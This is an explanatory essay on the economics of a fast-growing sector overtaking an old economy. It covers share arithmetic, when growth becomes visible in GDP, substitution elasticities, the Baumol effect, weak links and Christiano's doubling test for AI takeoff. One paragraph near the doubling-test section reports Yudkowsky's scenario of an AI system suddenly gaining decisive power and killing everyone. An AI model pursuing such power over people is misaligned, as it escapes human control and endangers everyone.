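# How a faster-growing new sector overtakes an old economy

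## What it means for a new sector to overtake an old economy

For thousands of years, world output took centuries to double, but since the Industrial Revolution a doubling has taken decades. One family of economic explanations treats this change as structural. A small part of the economy grows faster than the rest until it makes up most of the economy, and the whole economy then grows at approximately the same rate as that part. In these explanations, a growth mode is a long period in which total output grows at a roughly steady rate set by one dominant way of producing.

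*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), divides an economy moving between growth modes into an old sector and a new one. In Hanson's description, the new sector keeps growing "at its same speed" after it has become most of the economy. The economy's overall growth rate still rises, because the faster-growing sector makes up a larger share of it each year.

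In the same passage, Hanson warns that many activities grow much faster than the economy as a whole, but they "almost always slow down" once the size of the surrounding economy begins to limit them. For example, a phone maker can double its sales every year only until most people who want a phone have one. Very rarely, Hanson says, a fast-growing activity changes the economy so deeply that overall growth rises to match it.

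It is risky to assume that a sector growing at 30% a year will keep that pace, and the evidence for this is old and fairly strong. Burns (1934), in *Retardation in the Growth of Industries*, examined American industries since about 1870 and found that growth slowed in 92 of 104 continuous production series. The trend growth of pig iron, for instance, fell from 8.5% a year in 1875 to 5.9% in 1895. Burns attributed much of the slowdown to technical progress. New products take customers from older ones, then lose customers to newer ones. Better techniques also cut the demand for materials. American power stations, for example, burned 6.4 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1902 and 1.68 pounds in 1929. Simon Kuznets studied the same pattern in the 1930s, and Metcalfe (2003), in *Industrial Growth and the Theory of Retardation*, credits both with identifying it as a central feature of capitalist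 development.

Still, there are historical cases that look like takeovers, or attempts at them:

- **Farming among foragers.** About ten thousand years ago a few of the world's four million or so people settled down to farm, and, as Hanson tells it in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, their communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the world's population.
- **Industry among farmers.** Factories and the trades around them grew up inside economies where most people still worked the land, and in the countries that industrialised first they came to outweigh farming.
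- **Modern industry in poor agrarian countries.** In the twentieth century modern firms appeared beside a large traditional sector, the situation that W. Arthur Lewis modelled, and there the new sector has sometimes failed to take over.

### Growth rates, shares and contributions

In a hypothetical economy with output worth 100, the old sector produces 99 and the new sector 1. The old sector grows at 2% a year and the new one at 20%.

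Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a growth rate *g* it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which gives 35 years for the old sector and just under four for the new one. (Dividing 70 by the percentage rate is close enough for small rates.)

A sector's share is its part of the total, here 1% of output. Its growth contribution is the number of percentage points it adds to total growth. INSEE's *Contribution to GDP growth (national accounts)*, a definition from the French statistics office, gives the rule: multiply the component's growth by its weight in the previous period. The new sector therefore contributes 20% of 1%, or 0.2 points. The old sector contributes 1.98. Total growth is 2.18%, and nobody looking at the total would suspect that a part of it is doubling every four years. If both sectors keep their speeds and relative prices stay put, the sums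 change like this:

| New sector's share of output | New sector's contribution (points) | Old sector's contribution (points) | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.98 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 11.0% |
| 90% | 18.0 | 0.2 | 18.2% |

The time between the 10% row and the 90% row is the coexistence period, about 27 years in this example.

Official statisticians routinely publish contributions of this kind. The BEA, which compiles the American national accounts, uses the example of the last quarter of 2003, when GDP grew 3.6% and consumer spending contributed 2.2 points. The agency explains that GDP would have grown 1.4% if consumer spending had not changed. This is correct as arithmetic, but it is no guide to what would have happened, because households that spend less save more, and other parts of the economy would have responded. The same caution applies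 to any statement that a new sector "accounts for" a given share of growth.

A sector's share of output can be very different from its share of employment. If ninety farm workers each produce 1 unit and ten factory workers each produce 5, the factories have 10% of employment and 36% of output. The two shares need not move together. In Mexico, as the World Economic Forum (2014) describes, large modern firms improved rapidly through investment in technology and skills, while the old sector of small, unproductive firms increased its share of employment from 39% to 42%. A claim that a sector "is now a third of the economy" is therefore unclear unless it specifies output or employment.

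### What falling prices do to a fast sector

Prices usually fall in fast-growing sectors, so nominal output, which is measured at current prices, grows more slowly there than real output, which removes price changes. A firm that sells 100 units at $10 one year and 150 units at $7 the next has raised its nominal output by 5% and its real output by 50%.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computation grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while its quality-adjusted measure of AI output grew by more than 2,500% a year. Either figure can be correct but unsuited to the question being asked. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) warns that its inflation-adjusted levels are good for calculating growth rates but give a poor indication of a component's relative importance, especially for products such as computers whose prices have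 changed a great deal. The safe practice is to take growth rates from real output and shares from nominal output, as INSEE's rule for annual accounts does.

Whether a fast sector takes over then depends on how quickly its prices fall. The economist Bryan Caplan asked readers of Econlib (2011) how fast an economy grows in the long run if half its sectors grow at 4% forever and the other half stagnate.

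Some readers answered that growth approaches 4%, because the growing half eventually makes up nearly all of output. That is right at fixed prices, since after a century the growing half is fifty times its old size and the stagnant half is down to 2% of output. Tyler Cowen answered that growth falls to about zero, because the growing sectors become so cheap that further gains in them hardly matter. Caplan preferred 2% and thought both extremes absurd. He argued that growth would surely not approach 4% if only toothpick production grew at that rate, or zero if only toothpick production stagnated.

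Nick Rowe, another economist, argued in the comments that the answer depends on relative prices, which looks right. Suppose apple output grows 4% a year and banana output stays constant. If the price of apples in terms of bananas falls about 4% a year, it offsets the growth in quantity, so each fruit keeps half of total spending and the economy grows at 2%. If the price falls more slowly, apples come to take up nearly all spending and growth approaches 4%. If it falls faster, apples' share of spending shrinks towards zero, and so does the growth rate.

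The elasticity of substitution determines which of these outcomes occurs. It measures how easily one product or input replaces another, and equals the percentage change in the ratio of their quantities divided by the accompanying percentage change in the ratio of their prices. Suppose the quantity of apples grows 4% a year relative to bananas. If the elasticity is 2, the relative price of apples has to fall about 2% a year for buyers to take the extra apples. Spending on apples then rises about 2% a year relative to bananas, and apples slowly come to make up most of the spending on the two fruits. If the elasticity is 0.5, the relative price has to fall about 8% a year, and spending on apples falls about 4% a year relative to bananas. Products with an elasticity above one are called substitutes, and those with an elasticity below one are called complements. Caplan's 2% is the borderline case,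 where the elasticity is exactly one.

This also answers the toothpick example. As Erik Brynjolfsson pointed out in the same discussion, if people really wanted to spend most of their money on toothpicks, the toothpicks would have to be great, and an economy that made ever more of them would not be stagnating. The example sounds absurd because people want only so many toothpicks. If production kept growing, their price would collapse and they would remain a trivial share of spending.

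The same reasoning applies to the inputs to production. Jones and Tonetti model automation task by task and find that when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one, the slowly improving tasks limit output even after fast-improving machines perform most of the others.

### What the picture takes for granted

The two-sector picture assumes that one can tell the sectors apart. In Hanson's simplest version, which adds the two together, the old and new economies don't influence each other. Real sectors trade, compete for land and workers, and copy each other's methods. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farms adopted industrial technology. Hanson warned against reading the modes too literally as "farming" and "industry", because in the version he preferred, the newer mode does not outweigh the older one until 2020. Much of today's non-farm economy would therefore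 have to belong to the old sector.

To identify the new sector, Hanson looked for things that already grew at the modern pace before the economy did, and found scientific journals. Their number had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. This suggested to him, "though only weakly", that the real novelty was a way of developing and spreading knowledge through networks of specialists, which national accounts do not record as a separate item.

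AI is similarly hard to isolate in current statistics. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, explain that AI activity is counted within broader categories such as software, semiconductors and IT services, and that the large cloud companies publish no formal split between AI and their older business. The measured size of a new sector therefore depends partly on where its boundary is drawn, and moving the boundary will usually change the growth rate too.

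The other large assumption is that the new sector's growth rate persists, and Burns's industries are the obvious reason to doubt it. But a takeover requires less than Hanson's wording suggests, because a sector that slows down still gains share as long as it grows faster than the rest of the economy. Pig iron production, for example, was still growing 5.9% a year in 1895 after two decades of slowing, well above the average of 3.7% or 3.8% a year that the indexes of total production show for 1870 to 1930. Slowing delays a takeover and lowers the growth rate at the end of it, but prevents it only if the sector's growth falls to the rate of the rest of the economy before the takeover happens.

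In another chapter of the same book, *The Growth of Total Production* (1934), Burns pointed out that total output can grow at a steady or even rising rate while growth slows in every industry. One reason is that an industry's share of the economy can rise as its growth slows. An industry that grows 10% a year at a tenth of the economy contributes one percentage point to total growth, and if it later grows 9% at half the economy, it contributes 4.5. Another reason is that new industries keep arriving. A lasting growth mode therefore looks more like a group of industries that keeps producing new ones than like any single product, however successful.

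Hanson similarly argued in a later magazine article that, because of diminishing returns, no improvement confined to one small sector could raise the growth rate of the whole economy. He counted writing and computers among the great inventions that had not changed the basic growth rate. He thought the most likely exception was something that replaced human labour, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

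There may also be no separate growth modes. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth*, observes that the much faster growth of the last two centuries could reflect a new growth mode or continuous acceleration. If growth accelerated continuously, looking for a single new sector inside the old economy may be misguided, although the arithmetic of shares still holds for any sector, however it is defined.

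### The questions an estimate has to answer

Working out when a takeover happens requires answering six questions, and it helps to answer them in this order.

1. How big is the new sector, and how fast is it growing? Together with the growth of the rest, these numbers give a first date for when it should show up in total output.
2. Does its growth reach the total? Falling prices can eat up the gain, and so can slow complements.
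3. When does the new technology become profitable? People may know a method for a long time before it beats the old one on cost.
4. Who works in it? A sector that draws its workers from the old economy can grow cheaply only while there are workers to spare.
5. What must it buy? If it needs power, steel or food from slower industries, their pace can become its own.
6. How long does the old sector last? Losing share is different from shrinking. In the invented economy above, the old sector has more than doubled in size by the time it is down to a tenth of output.

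## Calculating when a fast-growing sector becomes visible

Adding the two sectors' output gives a first estimate of when the new sector becomes visible. This assumes that relative prices stay constant and that neither sector affects the other's growth. Falling prices and complementary goods can make the estimate wrong, sometimes badly.

### The share formula

Let *N* be the new sector's output and *O* the old sector's. Each year *N* grows by a factor of 1 + *g*_new and *O* by a factor of 1 + *g*_old, so the ratio *N*/*O* multiplies by

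*k* = (1 + *g*_new) / (1 + *g*_old).

After *t* years the ratio is its starting value times *k* to the power *t*. The new sector's share of the total, *s*, equals *N*/(*N* + *O*), which makes *s*/(1 − *s*) the same thing as the ratio *N*/*O*. The time the share takes to go from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is therefore

years = [ln(*s*₁/(1 − *s*₁)) − ln(*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀))] / ln *k*.

The new sector's share of the economy follows an S-curve over time. While the sector is tiny, its share and its ratio to the old sector are almost equal, and both grow exponentially. The ratio can keep growing exponentially forever, but the share must level off as it approaches 100%. As the share rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio rises 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, so the coexistence period is ln 81 / ln *k*, or about 4.4 / ln *k*.

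Total growth is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by the shares at the start of the year. Rearranged, that is

*g*_total = *g*_old + *s* × (*g*_new − *g*_old).

The last term, the lift, is the extra growth the economy gets because the new sector grows faster than the old one. It is a little smaller than the new sector's contribution to growth, which also includes the growth the new sector would have had at the old sector's pace.

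### A sector that doubles every year

Suppose the new sector starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while the old sector grows 3%. Then *k* is 2/1.03, or about 1.94. With total output starting at 100, the economy develops like this:

| Year | New sector's output | Old sector's output | New sector's share | Lift over the next year (points) | Total growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
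| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 106.0 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 112.4 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 4.4% |
| 6 | 6.4 | 119.3 | 5.1% | 4.9 | 7.9% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 126.6 | 16.8% | 16.3 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 102.4 | 134.3 | 43.3% | 42.0 | 45.0% |
| 12 | 409.6 | 142.4 | 74.2% | 72.0 | 75.0% |
| 14 | 1,638.4 | 151.1 | 91.6% | 88.8 | 91.8% |

The new sector's share reaches 1% after about 3.5 years, when the lift is about one percentage point, and 50% after about 10.4 years. The coexistence period is about 6.6 years. The share rises very fast around the middle of the S-curve, from 43% to 60% between years 10 and 11.

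The new sector doubles in each of these fourteen years. Because its growth rate stays the same, Hanson could search for the modern growth mode among things that were already growing fast in 1750.

If the new sector grows 4% a year and the old one 0.5%, *k* is only 1.035, and the new sector takes about 128 years to go from 10% to 90% of the economy. Several generations would live with both ways of producing, and total growth could never exceed 4% a year.

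### When the lift stands out from the noise

A fast-growing sector's boost to growth is visible in total output only if it is large compared with the normal fluctuations in growth and the errors in early growth estimates.

American growth has been fairly steady outside the pandemic. Real GDP grew 1.8% to 3.0% a year from 2012 to 2018 and 2.1% to 2.9% a year from 2022 to 2025, according to *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Across those eleven years, the standard deviation of annual growth was about 0.4 percentage points, and growth typically changed by half a point from one year to the next.

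Revisions are about as large. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, compared successive official estimates for 1999 to 2022. The early estimate of a year's real growth differed from the latest one by an average of 0.37 percentage points, ignoring direction. For quarterly growth at annual rates, the average gap between the first and latest estimates was 1.21 points. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) scheduled revisions back to the first quarter of 2021, so the growth figures above for 2022 to 2025 predate that update.

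Based on these numbers, a reasonable threshold is a lift of about one percentage point in annual growth, which is roughly two standard deviations of normal variation plus a small allowance for revisions. This choice is a judgement, but it hardly matters for a sector that doubles every year, because the lift almost doubles each year too. Halving the threshold to half a point would make the sector visible about one year earlier. In the slow case, where the new sector grows at 4% a year and the old economy at 0.5%, the same change would make it visible about 26 years earlier.

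Quarterly growth figures are too noisy for detecting a new growth mode, because an apparent jump in one quarter could disappear when the figure is next revised. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in that quarter at 4.3%, up from 3.4% in the agency's first estimate a month earlier. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 rose from 1.6% in May to 2.1% in June and 2.5% in September.

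Even a full year's growth figure can be ambiguous. GDP should equal the total income that production generates, but statisticians estimate the two from different data. American GDP grew 2.9% in 2023, while FRED's *Real average of GDP and GDI* grew 2.3%. That average implies that GDI, the income-side measure, grew only about 1.7%. The gap of about 1.2 percentage points between GDP and GDI growth is larger than the threshold.

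Recessions further increase the share a new sector needs before its effect is visible. A downturn that cut growth by four percentage points would hide a four-point lift, and the yearly-doubling sector would need about 4% of the economy to produce that lift. This would delay its appearance by about two years. A rebound, by contrast, can look like the effect of a new sector. American growth was 6.2% in 2021, far above normal, after the pandemic slump.

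A fast-growing sector is visible much earlier in its own data than in the total. Computers, for example, are conspicuous in their own data but very hard to find in total GDP. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product Excluding Final Sales of Computers* grew at the same rate as ordinary real GDP, to a tenth of a percentage point, in every year from 2022 to 2025. In 2021 the difference was 0.1 percentage points.

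### Why the growth gap matters more than the starting share

The share of the economy a sector needs to become visible is the threshold divided by the growth gap. With a gap of 97 points, a sector needs a share of about 1% to lift overall growth by one point. With a gap of 7 points, it needs 14%. If the gap is less than one point, the sector never becomes visible by this standard, even when it makes up the whole economy. The next table gives the results for an old sector growing 3% and a new sector starting at 0.1% of output.

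| New sector's growth | Share needed for a one-point lift | Years from 0.1% to that share | Years from there to 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 78 | 27 | 67 |
| 20% | 5.9% | 27 | 18 | 29 |
| 40% | 2.7% | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| 100% | 1.0% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

The fourth column shows the warning time, which is the time between when someone watching only total growth would notice the new sector and when that sector makes up half the economy. A faster-growing sector becomes visible at a smaller share of the economy, but it grows from that share to half so quickly that the warning time is still shorter. At 100% growth, the warning time is about seven years.

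The date at which the new sector reaches half the economy depends more on its growth rate than on its starting share. A sector that doubles every year takes 10.4 years if it starts at 0.1% of output, 13.9 years if it starts at 0.01%, and 6.9 years if it starts at 1%. A hundredfold uncertainty about the starting share therefore moves the date by only seven years. If the sector starts at 0.1% but grows by 20% a year instead of 100%, it takes 45 years instead of 10.4.

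The starting share matters less than the growth rates because it enters the formula through its logarithm, while the whole expression is divided by the gap between the growth rates. For slow sectors, a wrong starting share still shifts the date considerably (35 years for each factor of ten when growth is 10%), but an error in the growth rate shifts it more. The old sector's growth also begins to matter for slow sectors. In the slow case, if the old sector grows 1.5% instead of 0.5%, the coexistence period lengthens from 128 years to about 181. Most of the effort in making such an estimate should therefore go into the growth rates.

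### The four-year and one-year doubling test

The same arithmetic answers much of a well-known question about AI, which is whether its rise to overwhelming influence, or "takeoff", will be slow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) states it as follows: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected similar results for other lengths, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

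Start with an old economy that does not grow at all. Set its output at 1 and let the new sector's output, *N*, multiply by *m* each year. Total output doubles over the coming year when

1 + *mN* = 2(1 + *N*), which gives *N* = 1/(*m* − 2).

If *m* is 3, the first one-year doubling starts when *N* is 1, with the two sectors equal. Over that year the new sector grows from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the doubling starts, the new sector produces 1/81 and the total is 1.012, so output grows by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of doubling. Solving for the limit gives *m* = 2.97, so a new sector that grows less than about threefold a year passes the test.

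The result changes quickly on either side of the limit. At 2.5-fold growth, the total multiplies by about 2.9 in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is clearly slow. At fourfold growth, it multiplies by only 1.5.

Growth in the old sector makes the test easier to pass. If the old sector grows 3% a year, its output rises nearly 13% over four years, which counts towards the four-year doubling. The one-year doubling then starts when *N*/*O* is 0.97/(*m* − 2), and the same steps give a limit of about 3.2-fold a year.

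Christiano used this argument in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post suggesting that AI might have little effect on GDP until it was almost capable of transforming the economy. Christiano answered that if AI is a perfect substitute for people, total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output that triples every year is enough for the total to double in four years once human growth is included. One participant in the discussion made an easy mistake, imagining that AI's economic value would double every year until world output first doubled in a single year. Under simple addition that never happens, because a total cannot double in a year if one part doubles and the other grows more slowly. The economy in the first table passes Christiano's test a little over ten years in and never doubles in a single year after that.

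That same economy fails the eight-year version. Its first two-year doubling begins after about 9.3 years, and its output grows only 1.86-fold in the eight years before that. With an old sector growing 3% a year, the new sector can grow at most about 1.9-fold a year and still pass the eight-year version, but the one in the table grows twofold. A single economy can therefore count as a slow takeoff on one timescale and a fast one on another, so a forecast of a "slow" takeoff is incomplete unless it gives the timescale.

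Over much longer windows, a growing old sector passes the test automatically. At 3% a year, it doubles by itself in about 23 years. If the old sector is static, even a new sector growing exponentially at a modest rate will fail the test when the window is long enough. This fits the two historical exceptions that AI Impacts found, both from the millennia in which farming spread. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It probably also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the records for that period are sparse.

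In the same reply, Christiano thought AI output was then growing more than threefold a year, a rate that would fail the test if it continued. But he expected the takeoff to be slowed because people and AI systems complement each other, computers and other capital take time to build, and some of AI's growth came from increases in investment too rapid to continue. Other things could speed it up, especially if most AI systems worked on improving AI while only a small minority of people did. Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of it on cases close to the boundary. That seems sensible, because the test's result changes sharply around threefold growth.

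Christiano's biggest unknown was probably how large AI revenue would become before AI transformed the economy. A slow takeoff would be very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether to expect a slow takeoff would depend heavily on how one values speculative investments in AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt transition, rejected the framing in a discussion with Christiano. In the scenario Yudkowsky considers most likely, growth stays around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, so there is never a period of 3,000% growth to measure. The share formula describes a sector that sells its output into an economy, so it does not capture an AI system that gains decisive power without first selling much. Calculating that the sector will become visible in ten years is therefore no evidence that nothing drastic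 can happen sooner.

### Common mistakes

The most serious mistake is to assume that a young sector will keep growing at its current rate. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports data from the investment firm ICONIQ showing that fast-growing software companies' growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half with each doubling of revenue beyond $50 million.

Suppose the new sector in the first table followed that rule, starting from 100% growth. If growth falls by a third at each doubling, the sector takes about 11 years to reach 2.3% of output, whereas the naive projection had it reaching half the economy in 10.4 years. Its share peaks at around 9% after more than half a century and then declines. It never raises total growth by as much as half a percentage point. If growth falls by half at each doubling, the share peaks at about 1.6%.

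That is probably too pessimistic for a whole sector, since new firms can keep arriving after the early ones slow down. Some firms are also exceptions, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have so far kept growing by more than 100% a year with revenues well into the billions. Still, an estimate that holds growth constant for a decade should come with a reason for that assumption and a second calculation in which growth slows.

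When prices are rising, comparing a sector's nominal growth with the real growth of the rest of the economy makes the sector's share seem to rise faster than it does. In its second estimate for the second quarter of 2026, BEA (2026) put American growth at annual rates of 8.0% in current dollars and 1.5% in real terms. Suppose a sector's revenue grows 20% a year, and those two rates continue for the rest of the economy. Using the nominal rate for the rest, the sector takes about 42 years to go from 10% to 90% of spending. Using the real rate gives 26 years, because it removes inflation from the rest's growth but not from the sector's.

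The formula for the ratio therefore requires the same kind of growth rate, real or nominal, for both sectors. If the question is about shares of spending, both rates should be nominal. Calculating how much the new sector lifts real growth still requires real growth rates and nominal shares, as explained earlier. Shares of real GDP would not add up to 100% because, as BEA notes, the components of GDP in chained dollars do not sum to the total.

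The last mistake is to count sales instead of value added. FRED defines GDP as the value of the goods and services an economy produces, less the value of those it uses up in production. A company that sells $50 billion of services and uses $35 billion of purchased computing and electricity to provide them adds $15 billion to GDP. If its computing supplier also belongs to the new sector, the supplier's value added also counts toward the sector, but only once.

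Using the company's $50 billion in sales instead of its $15 billion in value added would overstate its share more than threefold. For a sector that doubles every year, this brings the projected dates forward by a little under two years, which is tolerable. The error is worse when purchases grow faster than sales, because using sales then also overstates the growth rate, to which the estimate is most sensitive. If the company's sales double to $100 billion while its purchases rise from $35 billion to $80 billion, its value added rises from $15 billion to $20 billion, which is growth of only 33%.

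## Deciding whether fast growth in one sector reaches the whole economy

Adding the two sectors' outputs together assumes that the new sector's output can perfectly replace the old sector's. This assumption fits ordinary products poorly, since no amount of computing can replace food. When the products are imperfect substitutes, whether fast growth in one sector reaches the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution between them and on how quickly work moves from the slow sector's methods to the fast sector's.

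### The CES function

Economists commonly combine unlike products with a CES function, a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution. If *F* is the fast sector's output and *S* the slow sector's, total output is

*Y* = [*a* × *F*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *S*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and *a* is a weight for how much buyers value the fast product. When σ is infinite, ρ equals 1 and the function is a weighted sum. When σ is 1, the function becomes *F*^*a* × *S*^(1 − *a*). Hanson also uses a CES function to combine the growth modes in his preferred version.

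If each product's price equals the value of an extra unit to buyers, the fast sector's share of spending, *s*, follows

*s*/(1 − *s*) = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*F*/*S*)^ρ.

Total growth is still the average of the two growth rates, weighted by these shares. The only difference from simple addition is that the logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*) changes 1 − 1/σ times as fast. That factor is one half when σ is 2, zero when σ is 1, and minus one when σ is 0.5.

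Suppose the fast sector grows 20% a year and the slow one 2%, both compounded continuously, and the fast sector starts with 10% of spending. Total growth then develops like this:

| Year | Simple addition | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| 25 | 18.4% | 11.2% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 3.8% | 2.0% |

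If the two sectors' outputs are substitutes, the fast sector still takes over and total growth approaches 20%, but with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2, the two sectors coexist for 49 years instead of 24. If the elasticity is one, total growth stays at 3.8% forever. If the outputs are complements, the fast sector's share of spending falls from 10% to 1.8% in ten years and total growth falls back to the slow sector's 2%, even though the fast sector never slows down.

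All four economies grow at the same rate in year 0, so a new sector's current contribution to growth doesn't indicate which column an economy is in. Whether the sector's share of spending is rising or falling is a much better guide.

### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often lose share to sectors that improve slowly. Suppose people have 100 hours of work to divide between haircuts and radios, each of which takes an hour, and they always want one radio per haircut. They produce 50 of each.

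Then radio makers become ten times as productive. People now spend about 91 hours cutting hair and 9 making radios, and get 91 of each. Output has risen 82%, and haircuts, where productivity did not change, now take 91% of spending because a haircut costs as much as ten radios. Another tenfold gain in radio productivity raises output by only 9%, and no gain in radio productivity can take this economy past 100 of each.

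This rise in the share of spending that goes to slowly improving products is called the Baumol effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and suggest that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### Farms and computers

Farming is the clearest historical case. Jones and Tonetti put productivity growth in American agriculture at 3.3% a year from 1950 to 2021, against 1.2% for private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023. By 2021, farms got roughly ten times as much from the same labour and capital as in 1950. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* gives agriculture as an example of a sector with fast productivity growth and a falling share of GDP. The share fell partly because prices fell, and partly because people spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer, even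 at unchanged prices. A simple CES function leaves out the second effect.

Computers improved much faster. Jones and Tonetti find that productivity in computer and electronic products, the industry that includes semiconductors, grew 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, which compounds to more than fortyfold. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same decades, American growth stayed near 2% a year.

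The share of business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti interpret this as the pattern an elasticity below one predicts, and they use 0.3 as their main value for the elasticity.

Computing's share fell, as expected with an elasticity (σ) of 0.3, but the size of the fall does not by itself point to that value. If computing had grown tenfold relative to everything else since 2000 and nothing else had changed, a σ of 0.3 would have cut its share from 4.3% to about 0.02%. Tenfold is far too low an estimate of that growth, but even with it, a fall to 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.86. More growth would put the elasticity closer to one.

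The two figures are compatible if firms kept finding new work for computers to do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, 0.3 is the elasticity between tasks when the list of tasks that machines perform stays fixed. Moving tasks onto that list raises the machines' share again. Confusing this elasticity with one that allows the list to grow can badly distort estimates of whether a fast sector takes over.

### A sector that keeps accelerating

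The complements column above is based on steady growth in the fast sector. If the sector's growth keeps accelerating, it might more than offset the sector's falling share. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with output quickly enough for output to approach infinity at a finite date. Let ν be the percentage rise in the sector's growth rate for each 1% rise in its output. If ν is 1, the growth rate doubles every time output doubles, and the output of a sector now growing 5% a year would become infinite in 20 years.

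Tom Houlden, an economist at Columbia University, gave the condition for this acceleration to reach the total in March 2026. Total growth keeps accelerating until the finite date if

σ > 1/(1 + ν),

provided that total growth is accelerating at the start.

The fast sector's contribution to total growth is its share of spending times its growth rate, so the contribution rises if the growth rate rises faster than the share falls. Once the sector's output is far ahead, each further 1% rise in that output cuts the share by (1 − σ)/σ percent and raises the growth rate by ν percent. The contribution therefore rises if ν is greater than (1 − σ)/σ, which can be rearranged to give the condition. The proviso excludes a sector that starts out so much slower than the rest that total growth dips before it rises.

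If ν = 1, the elasticity must exceed 0.5 to pass the test. In this example, the fast sector initially has 10% of spending and grows 5% a year, while the slow sector grows 2% a year.

| Years left until the finite date | Fast sector's growth | Total growth, σ = 0.6 (passes) | Total growth, σ = 0.4 (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
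| 1 | 100% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 1,000% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

For the first ten years, nobody could tell these two economies apart from GDP figures, because growth rises in both. A modest acceleration is therefore weak evidence that fast growth in one sector will reach the whole economy.

An economy can meet this condition without anyone becoming very much richer, because the condition concerns the growth rate, which a fast-growing complement can raise without adding much to output. In the σ = 0.6 economy, the growth rate heads for infinity at a finite date, but almost all of the very fast growth comes in the last few weeks. Even at that date, output is only 17% higher than if the whole economy had grown 2% a year, because the slow product remains essential.

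The condition is also demanding for AI software alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort gives 1.07 doublings of the research labour those chips can supply, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If that labour counts as the fast sector's output, ν is at most 0.07, and the elasticity σ would have to exceed 0.94. At the top of the interval, ν is at most 0.60 and σ would have to exceed 0.62. Reinvesting profits in more chips could raise ν. If each doubling of effort gives less than one doubling of labour, growth is not hyperbolic.

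These calculations keep the boundary between the sectors fixed. In practice, machines take over tasks that people used to do, which moves work out of the slow sector. Most of the current debate about AI and growth is over how much that changes the result.

### The case for weak links

A weak link is a task that production cannot do without and that improves slowly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI researchers' large ones to how seriously each group takes weak links.

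Jones and Tonetti begin by asking how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of costs, output rises by a factor of [1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth at 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

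The evidence cited for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks comes mainly from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of many such studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. These numbers are therefore upper limits on the task elasticity, which strengthens the case for weak links.

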